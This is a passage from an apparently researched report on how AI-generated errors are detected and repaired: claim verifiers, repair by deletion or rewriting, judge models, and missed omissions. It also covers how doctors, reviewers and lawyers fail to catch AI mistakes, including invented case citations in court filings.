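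| Wrong claims | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the verifier | 284 | 49 |
| Accepted by the verifier (estimate) | 452 | 452 |
| Total | 736 | 501 |

A calculation from the paper's figures suggests that the loop removed about a third of the errors, with a range of 19% to 62% based on the confidence interval. About 4.9% of the checked claims were wrong before correction and 3.4% afterwards. The verifier flagged 284 of an estimated 736 wrong claims, a recall of about 39% (range 23% to 75%).

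The calculation assumes that the accepted errors remained in the final answers. Most of them probably did, because three-quarters of the answers never changed and GPT-5.4 had instructions to change only the refuted claims.

The estimate rests on five errors found by one internist, and two of the five were the same mistake about the 170-beat threshold. A second reviewer might have disagreed about some of them. But even at the bottom of the confidence interval, the verifier would have accepted 95 errors, about twice the 49 on which the 1.7% is based. The internist reviewed only claims that the verifier had ruled supported. Claims it had ruled unverifiable also stayed in the answers, and the study did not measure how many were wrong.

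### Which claims a person should read

The disputed claims were wrong about twelve times as often as the randomly chosen ones, so a reviewer can use disagreement between models to choose which claims to check. The claims that the verifier still refuted at the end are even better ones to start with. The table applies the study's rates to all 1,920 answers, with 95% confidence intervals for the two groups of accepted claims.

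| Group of claims | Claims | Share wrong | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still refuted when the loop ended | 76 | 64% | 49 |
| Accepted by the verifier, disputed by GPT-5.4 | about 520 | 27% (10% to 57%) | about 140 |
| Accepted by both models | about 13,750 | 2.2% (0.6% to 7.8%) | about 310 |

A doctor who read only the first two groups would check about 600 claims, or 4% of the total. Those claims would contain around 190 of the 501 remaining errors, compared with about 21 in 600 claims chosen at random. But the other 310 or so errors, more than 60% of those remaining, would be in claims that both models had accepted.

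The internist's review combined a targeted sample with a random one, the two kinds described earlier, so the estimate had to weight each group by its size. Dividing the five errors by the 100 claims would have given 5% instead of 3.2%.

Getting a second opinion from GPT-5.4 costs more than the loop itself. Masimov and colleagues paid $6.34 for 906 judgements, or about 0.7 cents each. An answer had about seven accepted claims, so judging them all would cost around five cents, compared with 1.65 cents for generating, checking and correcting the answer. That is still far cheaper than a doctor's time. A reviewer would need to read about one disputed claim for every four answers.

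GPT-5.4 was not a fully independent judge because it had also written the answers and it read the same passages as the first verifier. A model from another company, running its own search, might expose more errors, but the study did not test one.

Some systems send people only the claims that the loop can't settle. *VERGE* (2026) extracts symptoms of early-onset colorectal cancer from clinical notes, and its verifier sent 367 claims back for correction. After up to five rounds, 61 of these remained unresolved, nearly all because their labels kept changing. The system flagged those 61, or 1.5% of all the claims it processed, for human review. This keeps the reviewer's workload small, but the reviewer never sees the errors that the verifier accepted.

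Four of the five accepted errors that the internist found involved a wrong number or a recommendation that was too strong. Masimov and colleagues estimate that a simpler program, which compares numbers and recommendation verbs with the retrieved text, would have caught these four. It would always flag a mismatch between 175 and 170, provided that the search had returned the passage with the threshold.

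## What to do with a flagged claim: deletion, replacement or rewriting

The cardiology loop rewrites the claims its verifier refutes. A system could also delete them or replace them with text from the source. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compares all three repairs on the same answers.

### The answers and the detector

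The answers come from a public test set that Niu, Wu and colleagues described in *RAGTruth* (2024). They had six language models use source text to answer everyday questions, summarize news articles or describe restaurants and bars. Two people marked every passage in each answer that the source contradicted or didn't support. In one answer, a model wrote that the best ultrasound pictures come between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy, while the source gave weeks 24 to 30. An unsupported passage counts as a hallucination even if it is true, such as a statement that a restaurant takes credit cards when the source doesn't mention them.

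The Leiden system first runs a detector, a language model trained on other RAGTruth answers, which labels each answer as a whole. The system then tries to repair only the flagged answers.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty, according to the human marks | 740 | 203 | 943 |
| Clean, according to the human marks | 176 | 1,581 | 1,757 |
| Total | 916 | 1,784 | 2,700 |

The detector had 80.8% precision and 78.5% recall, so it missed 203 faulty answers, which were left unrepaired. A typical detector of this kind would probably do a little worse, because this one came from the best of five training runs. One of the other four runs produced no usable output.

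### What moving the threshold costs

A program split the 916 flagged answers into 7,926 claims. A second model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, compared each claim with the source and estimated the probability that the source supported it. The 38% of claims that scored below 0.50 went to repair.

The researchers tested this verifier by matching 6,921 of the claims to the human marks. The 1,206 claims that overlapped a marked passage counted as unsupported.

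| Threshold | Claims flagged | Unsupported claims caught | Sound claims flagged | Unsupported claims missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,050 | 952 | 1,098 | 254 | 0.464 | 0.789 |
| 0.50 | 2,584 | 1,035 | 1,549 | 171 | 0.401 | 0.858 |
| 0.70 | 2,859 | 1,059 | 1,800 | 147 | 0.370 | 0.878 |
| 0.90 | 3,315 | 1,098 | 2,217 | 108 | 0.331 | 0.910 |

At a threshold of 0.50, the verifier flags three sound claims for repair for every two unsupported ones. Most flags are false because sound claims outnumber unsupported ones almost five to one. The verifier still ranks claims fairly well. Given one of each, it assigns the unsupported claim a lower probability of being supported 88% of the time.

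Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.90 catches 63 more unsupported claims but sends another 668 sound ones to repair, or about 11 for each extra error caught. Lowering it to 0.10 spares 451 sound claims but misses 83 more errors, or about five sound claims spared for each extra error missed. A threshold of 0.50 is therefore better than both alternatives if one missed error does as much harm as six to ten unnecessary repairs. If a missed error does more harm than that, as a wrong dose might, the higher threshold is better. The harm from an unnecessary repair also depends on its type, since deletion always removes the correct statement but rewriting may leave it intact.

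The share of claims sent to repair at the same threshold also varied by task. It was 49.6% for answers to questions and 34.3% for news summaries.

An unsupported claim is sent for repair only if the detector flags the answer and the verifier then flags the claim. If the answers the detector misses contain as many unsupported claims on average as those it catches, about two-thirds of unsupported claims (78.5% × 85.8%) are sent for repair.

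Some of the verifier's false alarms may be real errors that the people marking RAGTruth missed. In *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that when annotators rechecked 408 of the test answers, the number of marked passages rose from 86 to 865. Across the whole test set, their review found 1.68 times as many cases of hallucination as were originally marked. A language model chose which answers they reviewed, so the new marks may favour the kinds of error that models notice. Even so, the verifier's true precision is probably higher than 40%.

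### Three repairs of one sentence

One news summary stated that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The source supported the possible prison term but not the arrest date, and the verifier gave the claim a probability of 0.00.

| Repair | What remains |
|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing |
| Replacement with source text | "She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison." |
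| Rewriting by a language model | "She could face 15 years in prison." |

Deletion removed the supported half of the sentence along with the date because the splitting program had left both facts in one claim. If the program had separated them, deletion would have removed less supported text.

Rewriting can introduce new errors, as it did in the cardiology loop, so the Leiden system checks each rewrite. It rejects any rewrite that contains a number, date or name missing from the source, then runs the verifier again on the rest. The rewriting model produced 1,686 rewrites, and 913 passed. When a rewrite fails, the system tries a replacement from the source, and if that fails too, it deletes the claim.

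These checks don't ensure that the new text makes the same point. In a restaurant description, the system replaced a claim about the classy ambiance with a sentence from the source calling the menu "too scattered and overwhelming". The new sentence is supported but is about something else, and the study counts it as text that the repair kept.

### Which clean answers the system edited

The system edited about 8% of the answers annotated as clean. The detector had flagged 176 of these answers by mistake, and the system removed or changed at least one claim in 147 of them. It did not edit the other 1,581. The paper's abstract gives the share of clean answers edited as 83.5%, but that is the share of the 176 flagged answers only.

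But the damage to sound claims goes beyond those 147 clean answers. Deletion removed an average of 2.7 claims from each, or about 395 in total, while the verifier flagged at least 1,549 sound claims overall. Most of the wrongly flagged claims were therefore in answers that also contained an error, so a count of edited clean answers doesn't include them.

### Three judges, three different results

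The researchers had three language models judge whether each answer contained anything unsupported, both before and after repair. One was the Qwen model that had served as the verifier, and the others were Meta's Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma 2.

| | Text kept | Judged faulty by Qwen | Judged faulty by Llama | Judged faulty by Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 100% | 93.6% | 91.4% | 99.2% |
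| Deletion | 64.3% | 54.4% | 65.3% | 95.0% |
| Replacement | 74.8% | 61.9% | 69.1% | 96.4% |
| Rewriting | 80.1% | 65.2% | 70.5% | 97.7% |

Qwen judged 65.2% of the answers faulty after rewriting, and Gemma judged 97.7% faulty. Deletion lowered the share of faulty answers by 39 percentage points according to Qwen, but by only four according to Gemma. Qwen's judgments probably show the largest improvement partly because Qwen was also the verifier and had already rejected the claims that the system deleted.

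All three judge models were far stricter than the people who marked the answers. Of the 176 flagged answers that people had considered free of errors, Qwen classified 74.4% as faulty before any repair, Llama 78.4% and Gemma 97.7%.

If a judge's error rates are known, they can often be used to correct its result, as in the study of Google's AI Overviews, but that correction fails here. After deletion, Qwen rated 54.4% of all the answers faulty, which is less than the share of clean answers it had wrongly rated faulty. The correction would therefore give a negative share of faulty answers. The true share must be above zero, because the verifier had missed at least 171 unsupported claims, which remained whichever repair the system used. So Qwen's error rates must have changed once the answers were repaired, perhaps because a shorter answer contains less for a judge to mark as faulty. The same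 calculation fails for Llama, so the judges' ratings can't be used to measure how much the repairs helped.

The judges do agree on the order, each finding the most faulty answers without repair, fewer after rewriting, fewer still after replacement and the fewest after deletion. Llama's difference between rewriting and replacement could be due to chance. The shared order supports the conclusion that all three repairs remove some unsupported text.

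The experiment is much weaker evidence about which repair is best, because its design almost guarantees that deletion will come first. Deletion removes every flagged claim, while the other two repairs remove the same claims and put some text in their place. That added text can hardly improve an answer's rating from a judge that only looks for faults, and such a judge would rate a blank answer best. As Mulakkayala and colleagues acknowledge, choosing between the repairs would require people to rate the answers for completeness and usefulness as well as accuracy, which the study did not do.

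### Whether more checkers help

If one checker misses a fifth of the faulty answers, an obvious remedy is to add more checkers and act on anything that any of them flags. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, tested this on ten psychology papers with ten planted errors each. Some errors were altered statements, and others were deletions of information a reader would need, such as how the researchers had calculated their main measure. Litvak added deletions because the models had found nearly all the errors in an easier first version of the test.

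The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 of the 100 errors and the worst found 30. Together, the general-purpose models found 91, and two commercial review tools raised the total to 93. Running the same model three times didn't uncover more errors, so the gain came from combining different systems.

Between them, the eleven systems that Litvak lists caught 93 of 100 errors, a large improvement on 71. But eleven independent checkers with the same miss rates would all miss the same error only about once in 6,500 errors.

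The test did not measure false alarms, which is a serious gap when every flag leads to a repair. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, and the eleven systems together made 3,641. Many of these must be duplicates, and some probably identify real flaws in the original papers, but nobody checked. Pooling the checkers' flags keeps all their false alarms as well as their catches. If each of eleven checkers wrongly flagged 5% of sound claims, independently of the others, together they would wrongly flag 43% of sound claims.

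In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) measured false alarms. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning, then had twelve AI reviewers read both the altered papers and clean copies. The false-positive rate was below 10% for most reviewers. This rate covers only clear objections, because a model had first set aside the tentative ones.

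The study also suggests that adding a checker that retrieves sources is more worthwhile in some fields than in others. The study's own system, Skepthical, retrieves the papers an article cites and compares them with what the article says about them. In astrophysics it found 46.7% of the planted citation errors, and no other reviewer found more than 26.7%. In machine learning it found 53.3%, while three reviewers that weren't required to retrieve the cited papers found 58% to 60%. The models apparently knew the machine learning literature better, so retrieving the papers added little.

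Results on planted errors may be too favourable. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, trained detectors on several test sets. The detectors scored 99.6% on a measure combining precision and recall when the errors came from a model told to hallucinate, but only 66% to 69% on errors that models had made unprompted. Litvak made the planted errors subtle, which may reduce this problem, but it is unknown how closely they resemble natural errors.

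### Why the checkers missed omissions

The seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statements about preregistration and about reporting every measure the researchers used. Without these statements, a reader can't rule out that the researchers reported their results selectively. Litvak doesn't report how many of the 100 errors were omissions, so the share of omissions that the systems caught is unknown.

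Deleting a flagged claim can create an omission, which a claim-by-claim verifier can't detect because it checks only the claims that are present. Once the system has removed the sentence about the woman's arrest, a second check of the summary will find nothing wrong, although the reader no longer learns that she could face 15 years in prison.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, compared how well AI judges detect omissions and other errors in clinical notes of the kind that AI tools write from recorded consultations. They made 500 pairs of notes that were identical except for one error, which was a missing fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in the rest. Eight designs of AI judge scored the notes against the consultation transcript. Depending on the design, the judge gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs with an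 addition or alteration, but in only 50% to 63% of pairs with an omission, where guessing would give 50%. Rewording the instructions or taking a vote among several verdicts didn't solve the problem.

*AbsenceBench* (2025) reports that models are poor at finding omissions even when they have the complete text beside the shortened one, and that the task gets harder when less text is missing.

In medicine, the most serious errors are often omissions. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language models and four clinical RAG tools on cases that doctors had referred to specialists for advice. Following the AI's recommendations could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test, and these would remain even if a verifier caught every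 false claim in the answers.

Adding layers doesn't help if none of them looks for omissions. The six-layer FlowX.AI design described earlier relies on multiplying the layers' miss rates, but if every layer misses every omission, the combined miss rate for omissions is still 100%. Răduță and colleagues list nine kinds of failure and the layer meant to contain each, but leaving important information out of an answer is not among them.

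The researchers' test on RAGTruth also shows that a second check can add nothing, even for the errors it looks for. A language model used as a judge ranked a faulty answer as riskier than a clean one 84.6% of the time. Averaging its score with one from a program that matches words and numbers to the source lowered this to 84.1%. The researchers conclude that the scores need a better method of combination, and they acknowledge they haven't tested all six layers together.

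Changing the task did help in the clinical notes. Fox and colleagues had a model first list the facts established in the transcript, then check whether each one appeared in the note, which gave it something definite to look for. One version flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the complete ones. A version that did everything in a single step flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. Both still missed most of the omissions, and both failed when the missing fact was mentioned again elsewhere in the note.

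The method also needs a source that contains everything the answer should include. A transcript comes close for a clinical note. For an open question about treatment, someone would have to compile one from guidelines and the patient's records, and the check would miss anything they left out.

Omissions that a repair creates are easier to deal with, because the system can record where it deleted something. *AbsenceBench* reports that models find missing text much more easily when a placeholder marks the gap. A system that deletes unsupported claims could leave a placeholder for the next checker or the reader, though the Leiden experiment didn't test this.

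## Doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages with planted errors

Primary care doctors get almost 50 electronic messages from patients a day, according to Joshua Biro and Raj Ratwani in *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*. More than 100 health systems use AI to help with the replies. The AI drafts an answer, and a doctor is supposed to read it, correct it and send it. Full review by an expert should catch far more errors than a spot check, including the omissions that automated verifiers overlook. Biro, Ratwani and colleagues tested this kind of review in a simulation, which the journal *npj Digital Medicine* published in April 2025.

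### Four errors in 18 drafts

Twenty primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area each reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained an error. One misspelled a medication's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third failed to convey how urgent a possible blood clot was. The fourth offered general advice about stomach viruses in reply to a message describing a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that needs urgent treatment.

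Between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors missed each error, according to the medical reference service epocrates. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that doctors missed two-thirds of the errors on average. Only one doctor corrected all four. The ketoacidosis draft was the most dangerous, but only five doctors flagged it.

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* adds that 35% to 45% of the doctors (seven to nine) sent each faulty draft unedited. At least four others must therefore have edited each draft but left the error in. A hospital that uses edit counts to check whether doctors are reviewing drafts would count these doctors as careful reviewers.

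Of the 20 doctors, 19 found the drafts helpful, 18 trusted them and 16 agreed that the drafts reduced their mental workload. Fifteen thought the drafts were safe to use, although 19 of the 20 had just sent at least one with an error in it.

The worked example at the start assumed a reader who notices 60% of errors, but these doctors corrected about a third. At that rate, reading all 1,000 claims in the example would remove about six of the 19 remaining errors instead of 11.

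The study is too small to give a precise rate, and all the doctors worked in one hospital system. If five of 20 doctors flag an error, the true share could be from about 9% to 49%. The four planted errors also can't represent everything an AI tool gets wrong. The researchers scored the messages the doctors sent, so a doctor who noticed the misspelled drug name but left it in because it seemed harmless counts as having missed it. The doctors may also have read less carefully than usual because no real patient was waiting, or more carefully because they knew researchers would look at their work.

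### Would the doctors have made the same mistakes alone?

No group of doctors answered the same messages without drafts, so the simulation can't show how many of the misses were due to automation bias. Some doctors might have mistaken the ketoacidosis for a stomach bug even without a draft.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

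| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of these mammograms right.

AI training doesn't remove the effect either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.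 Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the others 84.9%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the difference on those cases was about 28 points.

Both experiments compare a group given wrong advice with a group given correct advice, not with a group given none. Part of each gap therefore comes from correct advice helping one group rather than from automation bias.

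*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence, because doctors answered each question before seeing the answer from an AI system called CORA. The study gave 46 doctors 16 dermatology questions each. After answering each one, they saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited, and could change their own. In 48 cases, the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong. The doctors gave up their correct answer in 17 of these cases (35%). A few may have guessed the right answer, but lack of knowledge can't explain the rest.

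People may also defer to any answer already on the page, whoever wrote it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, separated the two effects by changing only the label. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work marked 5 out of 10, and told some that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI system had. The fair mark was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others, and it was easy to work out because a list beside the work showed which of the five answers were correct.

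When the fair mark was 8, the teachers' marks were on average 1.4 points away from it if the 5 was labelled as a colleague's and 1.6 points away if it was labelled as AI's. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, the gap was 22% larger under the AI label, though the raw averages differ by only about 14%. When the fair mark was 2, the label made no significant difference. The experiment measured how far the marks were from the fair one, not how many teachers changed the 5, although Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes the result as a lower likelihood of correction.

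The label affected the teachers less than the mark they were shown. That mark, a 5, was three points from the fair one, and the teachers' own marks were still about 1.5 points off even when they thought a colleague had given it. Much of what looks like trust in AI is probably reluctance to move far from a number someone has already written down.

### Other reasons why careful people miss errors

Some errors are hard to recognise. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The table with the source figures was on the same screen. Participants caught 82% of the errors that involved a mistyped or invented number and about 77% of those that took a number from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to apply the rules for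 what counts as an emission, although the rules were on the screen too.

Doctors' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Those sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. The researchers measured attitudes but did not change them, so the result doesn't show that making people more sceptical would improve their work.

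Doctors may also miss errors because the text is fluent, since a wrong diagnosis in confident, well-organised prose looks like a right one. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this explanation plausible but found no study that tested it directly. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) has related evidence from programming. Its 36 participants worked with an AI agent that sometimes produced code with defects that caused no visible failure. Those who missed the defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that couldn't have exposed the problem, and others saw the evidence but misread it.

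Time pressure probably makes all this worse. Primary care doctors spend more than half their day on messages and records, according to Biro and Ratwani. Beck and colleagues cite an experiment in which people stayed closer to an AI's suggestion when they had less time to decide.

Reviewers may not correct the worst mistakes any more often than smaller ones. In *Putting a human in the loop* (2024), people monitored an algorithm that predicted how well others had performed. They adjusted 60% of the predictions with the largest errors and 64% of those with smaller errors. Their adjustments to the badly wrong predictions were also smaller.

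### When errors are rare

In the simulation, 22% of the drafts contained an error. A tool with that error rate would probably not stay in use for long. Most reviewers face much rarer errors, which are harder to catch. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a study of search tasks in cancer screening, cites an artificial baggage-screening experiment in which the share of targets that people missed rose four-fold when researchers cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the same effect.

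Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of errors when half of 1,000 drafts are wrong, and 40% when only 1% are. Then 50 errors get through in the first case and four in the second. Patients are much better off with the more accurate AI, but the reviewer then catches only six errors in 1,000 drafts, and a hospital that assumed a 10% miss rate would expect one error to get through instead of four.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, found a likely reason. They had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls more than 1,400 times each, and regularly asked them whether their minds had wandered. The T appeared on half of the screens for some participants and on 10% for the others. The 10% group missed a larger share of the Ts, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the difference. All these experiments use pictures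 or shapes. Reading a message takes more thought than looking for a T, so the size of the effect could be quite different for AI drafts.

An AI that is rarely wrong can also do little harm in total, even if its reviewers are far from perfect. In a trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 readings with AI assistance, and the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of them. AI assistance turned 477 wrong diagnoses into right ones. Accuracy got worse in 32 readings, and the pathologist had adopted a wrong AI answer in only 12 of those. Those 12 are a tenth of the AI's errors, but the pathologists may have got some of the 120 wrong without help, and so had no correct diagnosis to change.

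### Answering first, with the evidence at hand

If a doctor writes down an answer before seeing the AI's, the AI can't shape the doctor's first impression. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had people judge defendants in criminal cases and varied whether they saw the AI's advice before or after making their own judgement. Wrong advice did more harm when people saw it first.

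The doctors in the study by Chanda and colleagues answered once before using CORA and again afterwards. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. No group reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the gain may have come from thinking about the question a second time. Whether people give their own answer before or after seeing the AI's may also matter less for diagnosis than for judging defendants. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a randomized trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either study.

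CORA also put the evidence beside its answer, as a well-designed review screen should, and the doctors judged whether each cited passage supported it.

| | Doctor thought a citation supported CORA's answer | Doctor thought none did |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, doctor wrong at first: doctor switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, doctor right at first: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

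When the doctors found no support for a wrong answer in the citations, they almost always resisted it, which is how linked sources are meant to work. But when a passage seemed to support the wrong answer, they gave up the right one in 15 of 23 cases. Such a passage is typically about the right disease or drug but lacks the fact that decides the question, a fault that the audits of medical citations also found often.

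The numbers in the bottom row are small, and the researchers did not experimentally vary the citations, so the questions with a misleading passage may also have been the ones the doctors were least sure about. The participants also couldn't look anything up elsewhere, as a doctor with doubts normally would. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that showing the source makes review safe. Visual explanations have a similar weakness. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not eliminate the harm.

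### Warnings, planted errors and other remedies

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a warning that varies by case. Seventy-two doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases using recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light on each recommendation. The average rating from three models of different families determined the light's colour, which is similar to how the cardiology study used model disagreement to direct reviewers.

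Doctors who saw the lights scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the lights from the effect of the benchmark figure. The errors were planted, and three models may detect planted errors more easily than the errors language models make on their own, which different models tend to share. A green light on a shared error could make a doctor trust the error more, much as a misleading citation does.

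A general warning takes less effort. In an experiment from *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who were warned said afterwards that they had noticed errors in the AI's results, compared with 81.6% of those who were not. But noticing some errors is a weak measure of how well people catch them, and the two groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI had been wrong.

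Airports routinely plant pictures of guns or explosives in the scans of real bags, then tell screeners about each picture once they spot it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this approach on 102 students who looked for a T that appeared on 10% of screens. Adding 50 screens with a known target, and giving feedback after each, made the students better at finding the real targets, with hardly any more false alarms. An earlier experiment in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* also improved detection this way, but it increased false alarms.

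The benefit depended on the planted targets looking like the real ones. For patient messages, this suggests that planting wrong doses would make doctors better at finding wrong doses but do little to help them catch a missed ketoacidosis. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* also found that planted cases did not improve detection more than having two people read each image.

Whether or not planting errors makes reviewers more attentive, it lets the organisation measure what share of errors they catch, because it knows where the planted errors are. It needs that share to estimate the true error rate from the errors found in a spot check. With live messages, the software would have to keep any planted errors that doctors missed from reaching patients.

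Having fewer items to check may not help people catch more errors. In the nearest test, which Becker and colleagues cite, people saw half of the items at a time and missed rare targets as often as before. Forcing people to wait before answering did not solve the problem either, nor did showing them which parts of the screen they hadn't looked at. But these experiments split up single pictures and left the day's workload unchanged, so a doctor with ten drafts a day might still do better than one with 50.

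Beck and colleagues tested two changes that an employer might try. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no effect, perhaps because it was only 75 pence. Requiring people who rejected a figure to type in the correct one led to fewer rejections and more undetected errors. But participants also rejected fewer correct figures, so overall accuracy did not fall (68% with the requirement and 66% without). In medicine, a missed error usually does more harm than a needless correction, so the requirement would still make things worse. A doctor who finds a fault in a draft always has this extra work, because someone has to write the correct reply.

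Other remedies are still proposals. Biro and Ratwani suggest that software could highlight critical details such as drug names, but this would not have helped with the ketoacidosis, where the critical detail was missing. Leigh Coney, a consultant quoted in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, recommends rotating reviewers between teams, appointing an "AI skeptic" each week and comparing reviewers' confidence with their accuracy. He also recommends planting errors in AI output. Search experiments provide good support for this, but none of the studies above tried it as a remedy for missed errors in AI text. Goulas and colleagues are developing a course for teachers on overseeing AI. The trial in Pakistan is a reason to test such a course before relying on it.

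### The time that review takes

Most of these remedies make review slower, and the drafts already save little time. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per message, which implies that a reply normally takes nearly five minutes. Reviewing the drafts may cancel this saving. Another study of a New York health system, *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), found that 75 clinicians used only 19.4% of the drafts, and that the software also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that never got a reply. If both results held for a doctor with 50 messages a day, the drafts would save 200 seconds on ten replies, but glancing at each of the other 40 drafts for five seconds would take just as long.

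*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports inconsistent time savings, although many clinicians felt less burdened. Nearly all drafts in live use needed edits. AI-written notes of recorded consultations take longer to fix. In a second simulation that Biro and Ratwani describe, doctors spent almost four and a half minutes correcting each note. The 44 notes contained 127 errors, most commonly omissions.

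In the largest analysis of patient messages, Dartmouth researchers compared AI drafts with doctors' real replies, using 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors (*AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, Dartmouth, 2026). The drafts were often too long, included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details and failed to ask follow-up questions. When a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug wrote about constant nausea, the AI suggested that she might need to adjust her diet. Her doctor deleted this and asked whether she could be pregnant.

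The researchers conclude that doctors may spend more time editing drafts than they would writing the replies themselves. However, they measured only the amount of editing and left the time it takes to a later study. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and one of the researchers, guesses that drafts are clearly worthwhile when doctors change less than 30% of the text, and that at 75% it may be quicker to start from scratch. Doctors he works with report saving about a quarter of their time on short messages. Adapting the AI to how each doctor writes cut the editing by 26%.

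Less editing is an improvement only if doctors are still checking the drafts. If less editing counts as work saved, then the faulty drafts that doctors in Biro's simulation sent unedited saved the most work.

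## Court filings and official reports that passed human sign-off

Each doctor in the patient-message simulation reviewed the drafts alone, but more people read a court filing. One lawyer drafts it, colleagues may edit it, and one of them signs it. Opposing lawyers search it for weaknesses, and the judge decides whether to rely on it. Some citations to invented cases still get past several of these readers. Judges often explain in a written order how this happened, so review failures are unusually well documented in law.

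### Checks that nobody made

In August 2026, lawyers for a homeowner suing the insurer State Farm told a Los Angeles court that they couldn't find some of the cases State Farm had cited. One of the insurer's outside lawyers then reviewed her side's papers and reported seven nonexistent cases in eight filings, along with wrong case names and invented quotations. She had used Irys, an AI platform built for legal work. According to Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* (2026), she wrongly assumed that Irys checked citations and could draw on the Westlaw account her firm paid for. Irys now offers a citation check as a separate function, but it is unclear which features she had at the time.

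The judge ordered a State Farm attorney to pay $999.99, one cent below the amount that would have required notice to the State Bar of California, according to Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations*.

In a separate case in 2025, lawyers suing State Farm used bogus AI research in a brief. One of them had prepared an outline with CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini, then sent it to a second firm, K&L Gates, which used the research in the brief. He admitted in a declaration quoted by the ABA Journal that he had not told his colleagues about the AI. Judge Wilner wrote that apparently nobody at either firm had checked the research, in an order quoted in techyes' *Judge slams lawyers ai bogus research*.

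Wilner noticed that at least two of the cited authorities did not exist and asked K&L Gates about them. An associate thanked him for catching the two errors and sent a revised brief, which contained considerably more than two invented citations and quotations. Wilner wrote that the invented material had almost ended up in a judicial order.

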